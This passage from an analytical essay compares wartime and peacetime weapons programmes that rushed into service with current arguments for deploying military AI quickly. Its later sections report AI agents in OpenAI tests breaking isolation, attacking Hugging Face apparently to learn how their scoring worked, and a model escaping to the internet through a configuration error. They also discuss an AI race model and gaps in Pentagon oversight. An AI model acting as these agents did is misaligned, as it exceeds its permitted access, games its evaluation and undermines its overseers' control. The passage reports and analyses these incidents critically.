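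American peacetime programmes offer a larger sample, chosen less for fame. The sample is still selective, because Glass studied 14 weapons that the military deployed, which leaves out cancelled failures such as the Division Air Defense gun. Unit costs in the four most concurrent programmes rose to an average of 288 per cent of the original estimate, compared with 193 per cent in the five least concurrent. But most of the difference comes from one weapon, the Copperhead guided artillery shell, without which the average for the most concurrent group falls to 208 per cent.

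Other studies also found no clear pattern. Glass cites a 1977 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found no correlation across 62 programmes between concurrency and meeting cost, schedule or performance goals. In one of the tests by Birchler and colleagues, programmes that planned little overlap did worse than those that planned a lot. Managers may plan more overlap when they expect an easy design, which would hide some of the harm from overlap.

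GAO has been much more critical, especially of the F-35. Its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that high concurrency and inadequate knowledge were major causes of the programme's rising costs and delays. In 2012 GAO estimated that retrofitting the first 63 aircraft would cost the government $373 million, or about $5.9 million each, which was 3.6 per cent of their expected cost. The government's share of cost overruns on the same contracts was larger, at $672 million.

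The Pentagon's estimates of the whole retrofit programme's cost fell over time. Drew, reporting for FlightGlobal, gives $2.57 billion in September 2012 and $1.69 billion in a later report to Congress. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B* gives a still lower figure for the first 12 production lots. These sums are small compared with the $485 billion the programme will cost to develop and buy, but they leave out substantial costs. Drew's figure covers only American aircraft and allows for the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, paying half the retrofit costs in four of the lots.

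Skipping repairs also lowers the bill, but the option to retrofit equipment later is worth little if the owner decides not to pay for it. In 2017 the head of the F-35 programme floated a proposal to leave 108 Air Force jets short of full combat capability instead of paying for more than 200 modifications to them, according to POGO's *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*. This was only a proposal, and POGO is an advocacy group that campaigns against waste.

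The F-35's poor delivery record is stronger evidence against concurrency than the retrofit bill, since the purpose of concurrency is to get weapons sooner. Lockheed had expected to deliver 31 production aircraft by the end of 2011 but delivered nine, each more than a year late. GAO also acknowledges that caution can delay deliveries. The Pentagon cut its planned purchases through 2017 from 1,591 aircraft in its 2002 plan to 365, which meant fewer retrofits, but the armed forces would get many of their aircraft years later.

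The Pentagon faced the choice again when an upgrade to the F-35's computers fell behind. It refused new aircraft for a year, then began accepting them in July 2024 with reduced software (Defense One (2025)). All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, or about 72 aircraft-years of lost service in total.

Accepting the aircraft did not solve the problem. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that F-35s could perform all their missions 38 per cent of the time in fiscal 2021, but only 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed the latest fall partly on new jets that could not perform their missions because of the software delays, and also on corrosion and scarce parts (Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026)).

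Concurrency looks worse in this record than in the wartime cases, as we would expect from the decision rule. The United States had other fighters and no known date by which it needed the F-35, so *D* was small and even modest retrofit costs were hard to justify. In 1942 *D* was far larger. The peacetime evidence is more useful as a warning about *m*, because it shows that a rushed programme can easily fail to save any time.

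### Who bears the risk

The people who decide to rush equipment into service are seldom the ones who die when it fails. Admiral Land did not have to cross the North Atlantic in a Liberty ship, and General Arnold did not have to take off in an overloaded B-29. The decision rule adds up everyone's losses, so a plan could pass it while putting nearly all the danger on one small group.

Merchant sailors were civilians and could, in principle, refuse a voyage. But consent requires some knowledge of the risk, and in early 1942 nobody could have told them that the steel was brittle in the cold. Aircrew had even less choice because they were under orders. Disclosure still helps people who cannot refuse. The Churchill's handbook identified the parts that might injure its crews, whereas the Navy told submarine captains that their torpedoes worked and blamed the captains for the misses.

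Giving the sailors' deaths extra weight probably would not change the verdict on the Liberty. By the official count, fractures killed 26 people on 4,694 welded ships. At about 40 people per ship, that is roughly one death for every 7,000 places aboard. Suppose each death counts ten times, because the victims had not agreed to the risk, and a month's delay would have prevented them all. The delay would be justified if it led to fewer than 260 deaths among everyone who depended on the cargo. That is possible but seems unlikely in 1942, when a month's delay would eventually have left the Allies about 120 ships short.

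The B-29 raids from China look worse when we consider the crews, who risked their lives mainly to encourage an ally. A president may ask soldiers to die for a political aim, but he needs better reasons than Roosevelt had, since Roosevelt doubted that the job required the B-29.

Compensation also matters. A pension for a dead sailor's family makes the burden fairer, although it doesn't change *R* or *D*. It can also improve later decisions, because an agency that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Some F-35 contracts applied the same idea to retrofit costs by splitting them between Lockheed and the government. But such incentives depend on the contract's terms. GAO found that other terms in F-35 contracts let the company deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its fee for punctuality.

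Neither consent nor compensation can excuse a risk that gains nothing, such as the one from the Liberty's square hatch corners.

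## What the wartime record implies for AI race arguments

The clearest official case for deploying imperfect AI quickly is a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a form of the race argument, the claim that a rival's progress makes delay more dangerous than deploying a flawed technology.

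An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern language model on examples and reward the answers they prefer, rather than writing out its rules. The model can therefore learn something slightly different from what they wanted, and the difference may appear only in a situation nobody tested. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses it for policies that agree with one another. But in a passage about the race to adopt military AI, he probably meant the technical sense.

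### What Hegseth ordered and what followed

Hegseth told the department to arrange with its suppliers for staff to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive the department's own rules but not acts of Congress. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracts and hiring. He wanted officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

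In speeches that month he defended the strategy as overdue. Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026) quotes him contrasting an American "peacetime science fair" with the "wartime arms race" of the country's adversaries. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he called obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point, because soldiers can die when they lack a useful tool.

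Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the Pentagon needed to clear away old barriers, but say it has not built enough capacity to test what it adopts. In May the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluators. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumed an arms race without arguing for it. Outside a classified annex, Hegseth named no rival or deadline, and he expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future".

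The department has fallen well behind its own targets. Hegseth announced in January that xAI's Grok would join the department's AI portal that month, but Grok and ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

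In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the push for rapid adoption to the intelligence agencies. The 30-day target for deploying new models comes from Hegseth's strategy. Kane and Chaudhry say the memorandum requires this, but its text contains no such rule. The memorandum does require AI to be reliable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. That deadline is almost nine months after Hegseth set his target. Small Wars Journal notes that the new policy drops an earlier requirement for several layers of review before deployment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as "lip service".

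Auditors then found that few people were checking the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. The division in charge of "responsible AI" had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The six teams that identified risks may be the more careful ones, since teams that found none may not have looked for them.

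Congress may add some checks. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### The race argument in numbers

The race argument depends on three premises: that delaying gives a rival a large advantage, that failures do limited harm and can be repaired, and that delay adds little safety.

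Suppose that a delay adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing the race, a loss valued at 20, and removes 1 point from the chance of a catastrophe valued at 100. The two sides are then equal:

0.05 × 20 = 0.01 × 100 = 1

Small changes to these invented numbers reverse the decision. In the table, the value of the catastrophe stays at 100.

| Added chance of losing the race | Value of that loss | Chance of catastrophe removed | Harm added by delay | Harm avoided | Better choice |
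|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 | 1 point | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 5 points | 20 | 2 points | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| 5 points | 20 | 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 | Deploy |
| 5 points | 60 | 1 point | 3 | 1 | Deploy |
| 2 points | 20 | 1 point | 0.4 | 1 | Wait |

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do if one of them thinks losing the race would be three times as bad as the other does. In his sentence, Hegseth puts military AI in general on the "deploy" side without estimating any of these quantities. But the department uses AI both to fill in travel forms and to select targets, and the same answer is unlikely to be right for both.

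### How much a rival gains from delay

In early 1942 the Allies could count the ships they were losing each month, whereas the harm from delay in AI is mostly a forecast. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules that govern it. When its chief executive later proposed slowing down, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had said that whoever wins AI wins.

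That slogan doesn't define winning. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better top model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Until someone answers such questions, the AI race looks more like the feared "window" of vulnerability that motivated the B-1B bomber than like the Soviet missiles that the Pershing II was built to counter, because the danger could be real but is hard to check.

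Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and Hegseth writes about building on an existing American lead. If they are right, a few months of caution should do less harm than in a close race. Unlike a navy facing defeat, a side that is ahead also has a lot to lose from a gamble.

How much harm a delay does also depends on what users have in the meantime. Suppose a better model comes out every four months, and extra testing means the Pentagon deploys each one after 90 days instead of 30. Its staff would always have a model, but they would use the previous one for two more months out of every four. On average, they would lose half the improvement from one model to the next. By contrast, when a Liberty ship was a month late, the Allies had one ship fewer for that month. The 30-day target is easiest to defend when there is no earlier model to fall back on, or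 when the new model corrects a dangerous fault in the old one.

Acting "as if we were at war" makes delay seem more harmful without changing its actual effects. The United States did fight Iran in 2026, which was a good reason to hurry with the tools its commanders needed in that campaign, but not with every other AI system the department uses.

### Whether failures stay limited and repairable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.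 They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. But his reasoning is sound, because limited harm from a weak system is little evidence of how much harm a stronger one could do.

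The attack also shows why AI failures may not be independent. Liberty ships cracked one at a time, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which could influence one another through their messages, failed together within days. The Pentagon runs a similar risk if it gives the same few models to three million people, because a fault in one model would appear in every office that relied on it.

A developer cannot repair a fault it does not know about, and OpenAI's own report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), shows that the company was slow to notice one. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

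Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted much faster than the US Navy had with its torpedoes. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

But the repair was incomplete. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October with offline training environments (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)). Correcting one fault in the Mark 14 torpedo had likewise exposed others. OpenAI needed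 weeks instead of 21 months, but a second escape so soon after the first makes it hard to believe that no faults remain.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the claim, and OpenAI calls the suit unfair.

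Software is easier to correct than a ship's hull as long as its maker controls every copy. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall a stolen copy, and a correction cannot undo a strike on the wrong target. Unreliable AI is therefore safest where a person can check its output before anything irreversible happens.

Limits on use can serve the same purpose. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude directing autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It is unclear how these terms fit with Hegseth's order that contracts allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic insisted on similar limits, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security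 systems. A federal judge ruled against the department in August. The department was willing to lose a leading model over contract terms, so it did not always put speed first.

### What extra time would buy

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Some opponents of a pause still make this objection. The history of the Liberty ships supports it, since trials in 1941 might well have missed the cracking.

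He now thinks researchers have plenty to study in current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One event at OpenAI suggests that testing can find serious faults. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An urgent release would have passed that fault on to customers. In this respect, current AI resembles the Mark 14 more than the Liberty ship.

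But finding a fault is easier than showing that no serious ones remain, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety work removes. Anthropic provides the clearest example of what a company would do with the time. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also reports that the company had corrected over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

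These figures measure effort, so they don't show how much the risk fell. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Reviewing a delay in stages is sensible, since later months may achieve less. But unless he says in advance what result would satisfy him, the company could end the delay whenever it became inconvenient.

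Some precautions cause almost no delay. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to models, code and training data inside the company, and they can study a training run while it continues. The Pentagon could likewise have filled its seven empty oversight posts without holding back any model. Grok also arrived seven months later than promised, which gave the department time to test it. Before admitting Grok and ChatGPT to the portal, the department cleared them to handle sensitive unclassified data, but that clearance covers data security, not the accuracy of their answers.

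Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. But not everyone wants AI companies to decide how fast to go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. Amodei has since asked for federal law, saying that voluntary measures are not enough.

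OpenAI's pauses did not obviously ruin its position. By December it was offering its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). This is weak evidence about longer delays, but it suggests that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without serious harm to its position.

### When one side's failure harms everyone

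In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, argues that technological superiority does not necessarily make a country safer. He thinks militaries will have accidents with AI and other complex new technologies, however careful they are, and that the effects may cross borders. A country therefore has reason to worry about its rivals' faulty systems as well as its own, and to work with those rivals to prevent accidents.

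The wartime cases support only part of this. The Mark 14 and the B-29 show how badly designers can misjudge a complex machine before it enters service, and the Panther shows that a more advanced weapon can be less useful than the one it replaces. But the defects in wartime equipment mainly harmed the side that used it, and Germany lost nothing when a Liberty ship broke in two. If a faulty AI system could do serious damage on both sides, a government would have to count harm that has no precedent in the wartime cases.

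*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this shared danger mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

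Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety. To overtake, it must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then about what it can expect to gain. It will do this if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity (*d* ÷ *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 20 per cent, while doubling the enmity to 1 instead raises it to 80 per cent.

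"Racing to the Precipice" also finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when skill matters little compared with taking risks. Knowing more about one another's capabilities can increase it too, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety further. This finding doesn't count against Amodei's outside evaluators if they report on safety practices without revealing how capable a company's next model is.

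The model applies best if the first powerful AI decides the contest and a disaster cannot be repaired. Neither was true of the wartime weapons, so those cases cannot test its main result. But they cast doubt on its assumption that safety always slows development, since some precautions, such as rounding the Liberty's hatch corners, would have taken almost no time. If some AI safety measures are equally quick, even fierce competitors have no good reason to skip them.

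A rival's pace may also depend on one's own. If China slowed down in response to an American slowdown, the added chance of losing the race in the earlier example might fall from 5 points to 2, and waiting would become the better choice. If China used the time to catch up, as the Soviet army used Germany's delay before Kursk, the added chance would rise. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead; it might take greater risks to catch up. Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. Beijing has not promised restraint in return, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a hostile reply.

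### How quickly armies can adopt AI they trust

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect slower adoption than most people who talk about a race. They exclude military AI from their analysis, but the Pentagon's missed targets fit their argument. A company can release a model in a day, but an organisation that adopts it needs time to connect it to its data, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

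Wartime governments shortened some of these lags considerably. The Churchill tank, for example, went from specification to delivery in about a year. But governments usually found it much easier to speed up production than to get working equipment to trained users, as with the B-29 and the Type XXI. So an emergency can overcome much of the usual caution about adopting a technology even though the reasons for that caution remain.

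The campaign against Iran shows that a military already at war can use AI widely in dangerous work. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven dates from 2017, so commanders were adding a new model to a system they had been developing for years. As with the new part of the Liberty ship, the model is the part most likely to cause trouble.

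Another argument against haste is that it harms the army's own interests. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon similarly said in 2022 that trustworthy systems would overcome hesitation and so speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry add that users will work around a model if they do not know when it fails.

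The people who use a weapon have a strong interest in its reliability. Submarine captains secretly switched off their torpedoes' magnetic exploders, and Ukrainian soldiers stopped using a drone that kept crashing. But users don't always control what the military buys. The US Navy's weapons bureau defended a bad torpedo, and Soviet inspectors passed tanks they knew were faulty.

Bad advice from an AI system may also be harder to recognise than a dud torpedo. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people can trust a recommendation too much because it is fluent and gives precise coordinates. If they follow it and strike the wrong building, the weapon may work perfectly and the crew may report a success. Nobody will learn of the mistake unless somebody checks who was inside.
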